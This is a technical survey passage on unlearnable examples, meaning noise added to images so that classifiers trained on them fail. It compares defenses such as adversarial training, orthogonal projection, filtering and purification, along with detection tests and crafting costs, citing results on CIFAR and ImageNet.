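Adversarial training is a method for making networks resistant to adversarial examples. At each step, the trainer searches for the small change η that most increases the network's loss on an image, then trains the network on the changed image. If the search may move each pixel value by up to r, the trainer is trying to minimize

max L(f(x + δ + η), y), over all η with ‖η‖_∞ ≤ r.

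Suppose r is at least as large as the noise budget. Then one of the allowed changes is η = −δ, which turns the poisoned image back into the clean one. The maximum can't be lower than the loss for that particular choice, so

L(f(x), y) ≤ max L(f(x + δ + η), y).

A network with a low worst-case loss must therefore also have a low loss on the clean training images. A network that relied on the noise would fail, because the search could cancel the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier research that gives a more general version of this argument. The argument doesn't depend on whether other images carry the same noise, so it applies equally to class-wise and sample-wise noise.

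Huang and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, using a radius of 8/255 and three search steps per image, measured similar accuracy, with 85.64% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 85.56% for class-wise noise. The two forms were also close on CIFAR-100 (58.29% sample-wise, 60.31% class-wise) and on a vision transformer (75.44% and 76.35%).

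Most of the remaining accuracy loss comes from adversarial training itself. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same recipe reached only 87.16%, compared with 94.37% under ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about 15 points, from 74.14% to 59.23%. With three search steps, each training step also takes roughly four times as much computation. A poisoner might count that as a partial success, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* calls it a practical victory.

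The adversarial training radius doesn't have to cover the whole noise budget. Against noise made with a linear surrogate, which uses the full 8/255, adversarial training gave 79.25% accuracy with a radius of 8/255 and 83.36% with a radius of 4/255. Huang and colleagues kept the radius at 8/255 and raised the noise to 24/255, which is no longer imperceptible by the usual standard, and accuracy fell only to 79%.

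Robust error-minimizing noise is meant to withstand adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% accuracy on it after changing some of the training settings. They take this as a sign that such protection is brittle.

### Projecting out the shared pattern

Treatments aimed at a shared pattern are much cheaper. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed one called orthogonal projection. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

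1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 epochs. This gives a matrix W with ten columns of 3,072 weights, one column for each class.
2. Use a QR decomposition to replace the ten columns with ten perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. Call the matrix of these directions Q.
3. Replace every image x' with x' − QQᵀx'. The product Qᵀx' measures how much of each direction the image contains, and multiplying by Q turns those ten amounts back into an image, which the trainer subtracts.
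4. Train the final network on the results in the ordinary way.

If the classifier has found the ship pattern, δ_ship is a combination of the columns of Q, so QQᵀδ_ship = δ_ship. The treated image is then

(x + δ_ship) − QQᵀ(x + δ_ship) = x − QQᵀx,

which contains none of the noise. In practice the match is only approximate. Training the linear classifier for longer often made the results worse, perhaps because of overfitting, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest.

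Sample-wise noise can be written as a part that the class shares plus a remainder that belongs to the single image. Projection can remove the shared part. It leaves nearly all of a random remainder, since ten directions out of 3,072 hold on average only 0.3% of its squared length. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Form | No treatment | Adversarial training | Projection |
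|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random | Class-wise | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Random, four regions | Class-wise | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Synthetic | Sample-wise | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| Error-maximizing | Sample-wise | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
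| Autoregressive | Sample-wise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

Projection beat adversarial training on every class-wise poison. It also did better on the synthetic noise, as expected for patterns with a common centre. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise it recovered about 41 points, so a good part of that noise's effect seems to come from something the samples in a class share.

Projection failed on error-maximizing and autoregressive noise for the same reason. A linear classifier can sort error-maximizing noise perfectly when given only the noise, but the trainer has to fit it to whole images. On those, it correctly classified only 62.40% of the training images with error-maximizing noise and 53.97% with autoregressive noise, compared with 53.94% of clean photographs. The learned weights looked much like those from clean data, so projection removed a little of the photographs and left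 the noise in place.

This doesn't explain every result. The linear classifier could fit only 31.48% of the images from another poison, based on a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, yet projection raised accuracy to 82.21%. The result for error-maximizing noise may also be unstable. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the released projection code on a copy of that noise from Yu and colleagues and got 75.57%, about 61 points above the earlier result. The two datasets may differ in how the noise was optimized. In the same tests, autoregressive noise still mostly withstood projection, with an accuracy of 25.59%.

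### What projection costs

Removing the ten directions that best predict the label from clean CIFAR-10 images lowers accuracy by about four points, because those directions include some real content. On CIFAR-100 the classifier has 100 columns, and removing the corresponding 100 directions cut accuracy on clean data from 74.14% to 26.78%. These are only about 3% of all directions, but they best separate the classes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem with high-resolution images, which have far more dimensions.

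Images with class-wise noise fared better after projection than clean ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after projection was 51.23% with class-wise random noise and 41.83% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, compared with 28.44% for the sample-wise form. Presumably, when the noise is easy to find, most of the linear classifier's columns capture it, so projection removes less of the photographs. Adversarial training still gave higher accuracy for all of them, at 58% to 60%. Projection is therefore the better treatment for class-wise noise on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

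The vision transformer also did no better with projection than with adversarial training on three kinds of class-wise noise. Projection gave 76.01% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, 73.05% on random noise and 67.20% on four-region noise, while adversarial training gave about 76% on each.

### Why subtracting the class average fails

Subtracting the average ship from every ship looks like an even simpler way to remove a shared pattern. If m_ship is the average clean ship, the average poisoned ship is m_ship + δ_ship. Subtracting it from a poisoned image gives

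(x + δ_ship) − (m_ship + δ_ship) = x − m_ship.

The original noise is gone, but every ship image now contains a faint negative of the average ship, which acts as a new class-wise pattern. Clean test images don't contain it, and the trainer can't add it to them without already knowing their classes.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this subtraction on the synthetic noise and on the one-pixel shortcut of Wu and colleagues. Accuracy was 13.05% and 12.62%, compared with about 88% for projection in both cases. With the one-pixel shortcut, every ship has the same colour at the chosen pixel. After subtraction, that pixel is exactly zero in every ship but still varies in the other classes, so the network can use it to recognise ships. Projection avoids the problem because it applies the same operation to every image, whatever its label.

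### The one-pixel shortcut

The one-pixel shortcut is a class-wise poison that is not bound by the usual noise budget. For each class, Wu and colleagues consider every pixel position in combination with eight extreme colours, in which each channel is at zero or its maximum. That makes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 options for a CIFAR-10 class. They choose the option with the highest ratio of average change to variation in that change between images.

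Adversarial training fails against this poison. Accuracy was 11.08% in the original paper and 11.77% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, lower than the about 15% that both groups got without any treatment. The inequality above no longer applies, because the search can change a pixel value by at most 8 and the poison can change it by up to 255.

Projection raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 87.94%. The vision transformer reached 72.80% with projection and 10.17% with adversarial training. The linear classifier puts large weights on the chosen pixels, so the trainer removes exactly those pixels. A class-wise poison can therefore resist the best general treatment and still be removed using a linear classifier.

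It is also weak against treatments that change small areas. Cutout at its usual size covers any given pixel at most a quarter of the time, but it raised accuracy to 61.68%, probably because the network has to classify images by their content when the altered pixel is covered. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen augmentations, gave 71.18%, and the two together gave 79.70%. Error-minimizing noise, which covers the whole image, held accuracy to 25.83%, 51.66% and 36.26% under the same three treatments. Class-wise noise is therefore not always more resistant to augmentation, since resistance also depends on how much of the image the noise covers.

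Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. Changing four pixels instead of one reduced accuracy to 20.15% under Cutout and 33.51% under RandAugment, though the altered pixels are easier to see. Combining the single pixel with error-minimizing noise limited accuracy to 10.61% under adversarial training, 24.38% under Cutout and 39.62% under RandAugment.

Projection recovered only 39.43% from the combined poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call its error-minimizing part class-wise in their text but list the dataset among the sample-wise poisons. The result fits the sample-wise label better, because projection almost completely removes pixel noise and class-wise error-minimizing noise when each occurs alone, so it should have removed the two together.

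### Nonlinear transformations and purification

Projection removes only what a linear classifier can find, so Hapuarachchi and colleagues looked for treatments that also work on more complex noise. Their trainer adds altered copies of all the poisoned images to the training set. Some copies have their bright areas expanded (dilation) or shrunk (erosion), some are blurred, and some have one colour channel copied into all three. The trainer adds one kind of copy at a time, keeps it if clean test accuracy improves, and stops at about six times the original number of images.

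With the transformations, accuracy was between 85% and 91% on all 13 CIFAR-10 poisons tested. Projection did about as well or better on the three that are clearly class-wise. It reached 88.10% on the one-pixel shortcut (against 87.76% for the transformations), 89.1% on class-wise hypocritical noise (against 89.68%) and 90.09% on Provably Unlearnable Examples (against 85.89%). The transformations did much better on autoregressive noise (85.66% against 25.59% for projection) and robust error-minimizing noise (86.21% against 34.78%).

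These comparisons favor the transformations, which Hapuarachchi and colleagues tested on networks pretrained on ImageNet, while they tested projection on a ResNet-18 that started from random weights. With hypocritical noise, the pretrained network reached 79.77% without any transformation, compared with 18.59% for ordinary training from scratch, so pretraining accounts for most of the recovery. With error-minimizing noise it accounts for much less, since the same network reached only 28.62% without transformations. The researchers also used the clean test images to choose the transformations and then reported accuracy on the same images. A trainer without clean images might choose less effective transformations.

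Purification instead tries to reconstruct the clean image. One such method, AVATAR, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add random noise to a picture and then remove it, ideally along with the poison. In the same tests, AVATAR gave 91.65% on class-wise hypocritical noise, 89.29% on the one-pixel shortcut and 91.92% on error-maximizing noise, but only 36.00% on autoregressive noise. Apart from that exception, results were similar whether or not the images of a class shared a pattern.

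*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for D-VAE, which passes each image through a network that can carry only limited information and then rebuilds it. Accuracy was 88.95% on the one-pixel shortcut and 91.77% on autoregressive noise, compared with 93.29% for clean images treated the same way. This suggests that a purifier can undo both a shared pixel and noise with no shared picture.

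### Low-pass filtering and a response to it

A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes in an image and removes its fine detail by writing the image as a sum of waves and deleting those above a chosen frequency. Cai and colleagues applied one to poisoned images before training, and it weakened all five older poisons in their main comparison. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy before and after filtering, along with the form of each poison as Cai and colleagues label it.

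| Noise | Form | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100, unfiltered | CIFAR-100, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| Provably Unlearnable Examples | Class-wise | 10.62% | 23.60% | 2.62% | 56.23% |
| Synthetic | Class-wise | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% |
| Transferable (Ren and colleagues) | Sample-wise | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
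| Game-based | Sample-wise | 13.25% | 41.97% | 8.35% | 37.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the two optimized class-wise poisons withstood filtering better than the sample-wise ones. This advantage did not hold on CIFAR-100, where the filter removed most of the effect of one of them. The labels are also uncertain, because at least some of the rows seem to mix the two forms. For error-minimizing noise, the unfiltered figures match the class-wise results of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal, but the projection result that Cai and colleagues list, 65.17%, matches the sample-wise result of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

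The FUSE method trains a network to generate noise that works at every frequency. During training, it deletes a random band of frequencies from the poisoned image and requires the rest to remain effective. Another term in the objective rewards noise spread evenly over the frequencies. After low-pass filtering, accuracy was 10.13% on CIFAR-10 and 4.45% on CIFAR-100. Without the random deletion, filtering raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 57.35%, so that step accounts for most of the resistance to filtering.

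FUSE also withstood the treatments aimed specifically at poisons, with accuracy at 10.50% after projection and 12.23% after D-VAE. Cai and colleagues call the method class-wise, but the generator computes the noise from each image, so the noise is sample-wise by the usual definition. The failure of projection also suggests that the images in a class don't share a pattern that a linear classifier can easily find.

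More surprisingly, accuracy was only 10.80% after adversarial training, even though the noise stays within 8/255. Given the inequality above, this can happen only if the worst-case loss stayed high, the search failed to find the change that would cancel the noise, or the radius was smaller than the noise. Adversarial training had worked against older sample-wise noise even at half the noise budget, so this result is worth testing with several radii and more search steps.

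Strong compression still weakened the noise. Combining JPEG at quality 10 with a low-pass filter raised accuracy on FUSE images to 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images. Pretraining helped more. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, it reached 86.24% on FUSE images without filtering, about four points less than on clean ones.

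## Detection tests

Adversarial training and projection both lower accuracy on clean images, so a trainer would like to know whether a dataset is poisoned before using either. Ordinary training doesn't reveal the poisoning, because validation images from the same source carry the noise too.

Detection can mean flagging a whole dataset as poisoned or picking out the poisoned images from among clean ones. Some tests detect class-wise noise more easily than sample-wise noise, but they often detect sample-wise noise too.

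### Fitting a linear classifier to the images

The simplest check is to train a linear classifier on the suspect images and see how many of them it gets right. A linear classifier fits only about half of clean CIFAR-10, so a much better fit is suspicious. The trainer needs only the images and their labels. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported these training accuracies in their 2023 study:

| Images | Form | Training accuracy |
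|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 53.94% |
| Random, four-region, one-pixel or error-minimizing noise | Class-wise | 100% each |
| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 100% |
| Synthetic | Sample-wise | 100% |
| Robust error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 77.21% |
| Error-maximizing | Sample-wise | 62.40% |
| Autoregressive | Sample-wise | 53.97% |
| NTGA | Sample-wise | 31.48% |

The check exposes every class-wise poison in the table, and sample-wise error-minimizing noise just as clearly. It detects a simple signal of the class, whether or not the images share an identical pattern.

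The signal can be quite weak. Zhu and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between noise patterns from the same class, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Class-wise noise scores 1 by definition, while sample-wise error-minimizing noise scored 0.12, error-maximizing noise 0.025 and autoregressive noise 0.001. If each error-minimizing pattern consists of a shared part and an unrelated remainder, the shared part accounts for only about 12% of the squared length, which still seems to be enough for a linear classifier.

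The low score for NTGA, the poison based on an approximation to very wide networks, is hard to explain. Zhu and colleagues got 97.39% for the same poison and found a similarity of 0.78 within classes, which makes its noise almost class-wise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention a problem with the order of the images in the public NTGA dataset, which may have affected their result.

The check also becomes less useful as images get larger, because a linear classifier can fit almost any dataset that has fewer images than pixel values per image. This effect may already be visible in TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64×64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier fitted 49.38% of clean TinyImageNet and 31.71% of clean CIFAR-100, although TinyImageNet has twice as many classes.

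### Two detectors for whole datasets

Zhu and colleagues turned the linear check into a detector and added a second one. The Simple Networks Detection method works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier, or a network with one hidden layer as wide as the number of pixel values, on the suspect dataset.
2. Measure its accuracy on the same images.
3. Flag the dataset if the accuracy is above 70%.

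The hidden layer helps when the trainer uses random crops and flips, because these can break linear separability. Zhu and colleagues use only two layers because a three-layer network fits clean images too well.

Their other detector, the Bias-shifting Noise Test, makes all the training images much darker or brighter.

1. Split the suspect dataset at random into a training set and a validation set.
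2. Add the same number, −0.5 or +0.5, to every pixel value in the training set. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the unshifted validation images, and flag the dataset if it is above 70%.

A network that has learned what ships look like does much worse when the brightness suddenly changes, while one that has learned the noise usually doesn't. The validation images weren't in the training set, so with sample-wise noise their patterns are new to the network. It can recognize them only if the patterns of a class have something in common.

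These are some of the scores on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Form | Linear | One hidden layer | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Random | Class-wise | 100% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.84% |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 100% | 99.66% | 100% | 100% |
| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100% |
| Error-maximizing | Sample-wise | 80.48% | 98.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
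| Robust error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% | 99.40% |
| Autoregressive | Sample-wise | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |

Only the linear version misses sample-wise noise more often than class-wise noise. Across 30 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it missed six, including autoregressive noise and, on CIFAR-100, error-maximizing and robust error-minimizing noise. It caught all the datasets that are clearly class-wise. The network with a hidden layer missed one of the 30, the −0.5 shift missed one and the +0.5 shift missed two. A trainer who ran all the tests would have detected all 30.

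The false-alarm rate is much less certain. Zhu and colleagues found no false alarms at the 70% threshold, but they tested only three clean datasets, all hard for simple models. Linear classifiers reach around 90% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the linear detector would presumably flag clean MNIST as poisoned. A trainer who has only the suspect images doesn't know what score to expect from a clean version.

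Zhu and colleagues also didn't test any poison designed to evade their detectors. The robust poisons in their experiments are meant to survive adversarial training, not detection. To evade the detectors, a poisoner could start by making the noise fainter. At a budget of 1/255, a linear classifier fitted 76.63% of the images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 67.85% of those with class-wise noise in 16 regions. The detector would therefore flag the sample-wise noise but miss the class-wise noise, although noise this faint may do little harm.

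Stronger augmentation can hide the poison from the detector. When Zhu and colleagues used large random crops, colour changes and occasional greyscale, the network with a hidden layer fitted 27.41% of clean CIFAR-10 and 27.28% of the images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise. It fitted 35.20% of the images with class-wise region noise, so that noise was still slightly detectable. A trainer should therefore run the detector before adding such augmentation. The same augmentation also partly undoes the poison. ResNet-18 trained with it on the error-minimizing images reached 75.62% clean test accuracy.

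### When only part of a dataset is poisoned

Mixing in clean images weakens the signal. Zhu and colleagues ran the −0.5 shift test on partly poisoned versions of CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Form | 80% poisoned | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Class-wise | 86.24% | 77.53% | 65.92% | 53.07% |
| 16 regions | Class-wise | 87.15% | 78.77% | 70.53% | 57.90% |
| Error-minimizing | Class-wise | 85.38% | 75.18% | 62.07% | 53.44% |
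| Error-minimizing | Sample-wise | 85.06% | 73.66% | 71.59% | 70.73% |

The detector flags all four when 60% or more of the images are poisoned, but only the sample-wise noise when 20% are. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the usual summary.

That last result is doubtful, though. Even if the network classified every poisoned image correctly, it would also have to classify about 63% of the clean images correctly to score 70.73%, and the same test on an entirely clean dataset gave 49.08%. The noise alone therefore can't account for the score, which is also less than a point above the threshold.

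### Picking out individual images

A trainer with a mixed dataset would rather discard or treat the poisoned images than reject the whole collection. The trainer can look for them by checking which images a network learns unusually fast. Using a learning rate too low for a network to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly, Zhu and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 poisoned with either class-wise or sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

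*Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that uses this difference in speed. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows.

1. Split the mixed dataset at random into two halves. Train a ResNet-18 on one half and stop early, when it has learned the noise but little else.
2. Test it on the other half. Treat the images it gets wrong as clean, and give them new labels, so that "ship" becomes "clean ship". There are now up to 20 classes.
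3. Split the whole dataset again and repeat. The network now learns "clean ship" as a separate class, which draws the remaining clean ships away from "ship".
4. When a round relabels no more than 2% of the dataset, train a new network on the images that still have their original labels. Use it to bring back any poisoned images that the filter set aside by mistake.
5. Resume filtering until few labels change. The images that still have their original labels are the suspected poisons.

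The filter's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. If 20% of the images are poisoned, a filter that labels every image clean is 80% accurate.

| Noise | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every image | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| One-pixel (class-wise) | 91.1% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Error-minimizing (form not stated) | 83.3% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
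| Synthetic (sample-wise) | 79.3% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| Robust error-minimizing (sample-wise) | 79.4% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Autoregressive (sample-wise) | 78.7% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 82.4% |

The filter works well when most of the images are poisoned, except against autoregressive noise. When only 20% are poisoned, it is barely useful against most of the poisons. Yu and colleagues' error rates imply that it then found about 58% of the images with one-pixel noise, 18% of those with error-minimizing noise and 7% of those with synthetic noise. It did better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where its accuracy with 20% poisoned was 89% to 93% for the three poisons they tried.

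One-pixel noise was the easiest to detect at low poisoning shares, which fits the usual summary. But it also differs from the other types in size and in how much of the image it covers, and these tests include no matched pair of class-wise and sample-wise noise.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on autoregressive noise to its complexity, but speed of learning may be the more direct reason. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 peaked at 65.70% while training on autoregressive noise, compared with 40.80% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise. A network that is still learning the content of the images should classify clean images correctly. If speed is the reason, the filter should also struggle with class-wise random noise, where clean accuracy peaked at 79.30%, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it.

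Detecting the poisoned images helps the trainer little when many clean ones remain. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, training on the untreated mixture gave an average accuracy of 91.78% over the five poisons. Purifying only the flagged images with a diffusion model raised this to 92.17%, while purifying every image lowered it to 85.64%. With 80% poisoned, average accuracy was 87.47% with no treatment, 90.61% with only the flagged images purified, and 85.91% with every image purified.

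### Noise made by blurring

The detectors so far were designed for noise that the poisoner adds to an image. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, blur the images instead, using a different blur for each class. For CIFAR-10, each class gets a 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a filter. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. Each new pixel value is a weighted sum over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and the result is rescaled so that the brightest value is 1:

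x' = (s_y ∗ x) / max(s_y ∗ x)

Here s_y is the filter for class y and ∗ is convolution, which slides the filter across the image. The eight small weights add up to 1.2 on average, so they contribute more to a typical pixel than the weight of 1 does.

CUDA is usually called class-wise because it applies the same filter to every image in a class, such as ships. The change x' − x still differs from image to image, because the filter smears sharp edges but leaves patches of even colour even. As with autoregressive noise, the images of a class share a rule for producing the change, but not the change itself. A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 18.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 94.66% after training on clean images.

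Defenses against added noise don't work well on convolution-based poisoning, partly because the changes are so large. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* measured the largest change to any pixel value in each image, which averaged 0.54 of the full range, compared with 0.03 for error-minimizing noise. As with the one-pixel shortcut, these changes are too large to be canceled by adversarial training, which raised accuracy only to 44.4%. Orthogonal projection fails because blurring multiplies the strength of each frequency in the image, so there is no fixed pattern to project out.

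However, anyone with a leaked original could easily recover the filter, because one clean ship image and its blurred version give about 3,000 equations for nine unknown weights. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the owner deletes the clean images.

They also judged from a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, that the noise is not linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that linearly separable data can look inseparable in such plots. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier fitted 97.89% of the blurred images, so the simplest check detects CUDA. Their shift tests missed it, with scores of 13.62% and 25.08%. Both are well below the scores for clean data, but the tests treat only high scores as suspicious.

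In *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector for individual blurred images. They noticed that these images tend to be dark along the edges, presumably because the blurring filter reaches past the border, where the values count as zero. The detector sums the pixel values along each of the four edges in each colour channel, which gives 12 numbers per image that a linear classifier uses to decide whether the image is blurred.

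The dark-edge check was right for 88% to 91% of images on CIFAR-10 and for 99.9% on a 20-class ImageNet subset. Half the images in each test had one of three kinds of class-wise blur and half had other poisons, so guessing would score 50%. The tests included no clean images. Clean images would probably pass as unblurred, because the other poisons mostly change the edges very little, but an ordinary photograph with a dark border might not. A poisoner could avoid the dark edges by filling in the missing pixels with copies of nearby ones, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

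To undo the blur, they move every pixel by a small random amount. In matrix form, a blurred ship is A_ship x, with the same matrix for every ship. Their method, COIN, multiplies it by a new random matrix A_r for each image, giving

A_r A_ship x

so the ships no longer share a matrix. In practice, COIN draws a random horizontal and vertical shift of up to 2 pixels for each position and reads the image at the shifted point, blending the four nearest pixels. With a purely horizontal shift of 1.3 pixels, for example, the new value is 70% of the pixel one step away and 30% of the pixel two steps away.

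On CIFAR-10, COIN raised average accuracy across four networks from 24.92% to 72.41%, compared with 47.04% for adversarial training and 30.70% for projection. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 13.42% to 47.41%. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, COIN reached 37.48%, only slightly better than adversarial training at 36.60%.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* had already reported a somewhat better result on CIFAR-10. Sharpening each image by a random amount and then removing the high frequencies raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.25% to 78.53%. The randomness accounts for only a small part of this recovery, because sharpening every image by the same amount before the same filtering already gave 72.60%. The paper nonetheless credits the randomness with breaking the link between filter and label.

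### Scraped data

In all of these tests, the poisoners spread the noise over every class, and the trainers had hundreds or more correctly labeled images per class. These conditions differ from those of a large scraped dataset.

A person who protects their photos poisons only a tiny share of what a scraper collects. In the face recognition test by Huang and colleagues, 50 of 10,575 people had poisoned photos. If each person contributed the same number of photos, perfect scores on those 50 people would change the dataset's average by less than half a percentage point. A trainer might detect the poison more easily by comparing scores for each person, but if there were few photos of each, a network could memorize them with or without noise.

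Missing labels are a more basic problem. All the methods above except the edge detector compare a network's predictions with the labels, but scraped pictures often come with only captions or nothing. The owner also may not know which class a trainer will put a picture in, so even the distinction between class-wise and sample-wise noise becomes unclear.

False alarms could also be more common in mixed collections. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports this for a filter that targets a different kind of poison in captioned images. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source data, but 20% from a clean mixture of three sources in equal parts. Within the mixture, the rate ranged from 5.73% for one source to 41.42% for another.

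## Trials of cost and reuse on new images

People keep taking photographs, so an owner who wants lasting protection needs noise for images that didn't exist when the first noise was made. Class-wise noise lets the owner add the stored ship pattern to every new ship image, while sample-wise noise normally requires computing a new pattern for each one. Class-wise noise therefore has a reputation for being reusable and needing little computation, and sample-wise noise for needing a lot.

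### Crafting time

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues needed about 10% of normal training time to craft class-wise error-minimizing noise and about 60% to craft sample-wise noise. The sample-wise noise took only about six times as long, although crafting it produces 5,000 times as many patterns and computes 100 times as many gradients in each pass.

A rough count may explain why the gap isn't wider. Training for 60 epochs on 50,000 images takes three million gradient computations. A tenth of that would be enough for up to 30 class-wise passes, while 60% would cover only about two sample-wise passes. Class-wise patterns build up in small steps, so they presumably need more passes.

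Sample-wise noise, which gives each image its own pattern, doesn't take very long to craft in absolute terms either. Yu and colleagues timed three kinds on a server with one V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

| Noise | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | about 2,700 s | about 3,500 s | over 28,000 s |
| Error-maximizing | about 3,300 s | about 4,100 s | over 30,000 s |
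| Synthetic | under 3 s | under 3 s | under 3 s |

Generating error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 takes just under an hour, or 0.07 seconds per image. Synthetic noise is over a thousand times faster to generate and doesn't need a graphics processor. Error-minimizing noise is therefore slow because of the optimization, not the number of patterns. To optimize a pattern, the poisoner runs the image forwards and backwards through a deep network at least 20 times. A synthetic pattern takes 25 random numbers and one small matrix multiplication.

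Class-wise noise can take almost no computation to make, since one random pattern per class needs no optimization and can still make a strong poison.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives more recent timings for CIFAR-10, again for noise that differs from image to image:

| Noise | Surrogate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | None | 2.5 s |
| Linear surrogate | Linear classifier | 40.5 s |
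| Error-minimizing | Deep network | 1,650 s |
| Autoregressive | None | 15,230 s |
| Error-maximizing, fixed target class | Deep network | 40,140 s |
| Robust error-minimizing | Deep network | 54,460 s |

Sample-wise methods differ greatly in running time, with the slowest taking about 20,000 times as long as the fastest. Methods that don't use a surrogate can also be slow. Autoregressive noise, for example, took over four hours, perhaps because the program computes each pixel from earlier ones and can't easily compute them all at once.

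Error-maximizing noise took about ten times as long to craft here as in the tests by Yu and colleagues, while error-minimizing noise took about half as long. Different hardware alone would have changed both times in the same direction, so the crafting settings probably differed too.

### Noise from a linear classifier

The 40-second method replaces the deep surrogate with a linear classifier. It works as follows.

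1. Train a linear classifier without constants on the clean images, for 30 iterations.
2. For each image x with label y, take 30 gradient steps to find the noise δ, within 8/255, that minimizes

   0.9 · L(δ, y) + 0.1 · D(x − δ).

3. Subtract δ from the image.

The first term, L(δ, y), is the classifier's loss when its input is the noise alone. It makes the noise a clear signal of the label. The second term, D(x − δ), measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the altered image are from being equal across all classes. It removes what a linear model could have learned from the photograph.

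If every ship image carries the same subtracted noise, the trainer's network can learn to associate that pattern with "ship". This is possible even though the pattern lowers the surrogate's score for "ship", because the trainer's network starts with no association between the pattern and any class.

Across five networks, clean test accuracy ranged from 12.77% to 20.32% on CIFAR-10, from 0.99% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, and from 1.36% to 3.14% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy varied more on SVHN, with 9.12% for VGG-19 and 28.48% for MobileNet-V2. Training the linear classifier first matters. Without that step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.15% to 27.99% when the trainer used random rotations.

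An owner could apply this method to new pictures with very little computation. The CIFAR-10 classifier has only 30,720 weights, and the search for one image's noise doesn't involve any other image. At the average speed in the table, a new picture would take less than a millisecond. Error-maximizing noise also comes from a frozen surrogate network, so an owner could keep it and process new pictures as they arrive, though more slowly.

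Another option is to train a network that outputs the noise directly. *Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for photographs of faces. They train the network once, then pass each new photograph through it, and report that this is about 1,000 times faster than earlier methods.

### Putting old noise on new images

Huang and colleagues' class-wise results on CIFAR-10 already involve some reuse, since four fifths of the images carried patterns crafted without using those images. But all the images came from the same dataset.

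A harder test used class-wise noise crafted on ImageNet to poison CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 class received the pattern of a similar ImageNet class, chosen by hand. Accuracy fell to around 10%, the level of random guessing.

This shows that a poisoner can prepare class-wise noise without any of the images it will protect. The matching may not have been necessary, since random patterns with no connection to ships or birds do about as well. The noise probably works because every image in a class carries the same pattern and different classes carry different ones.

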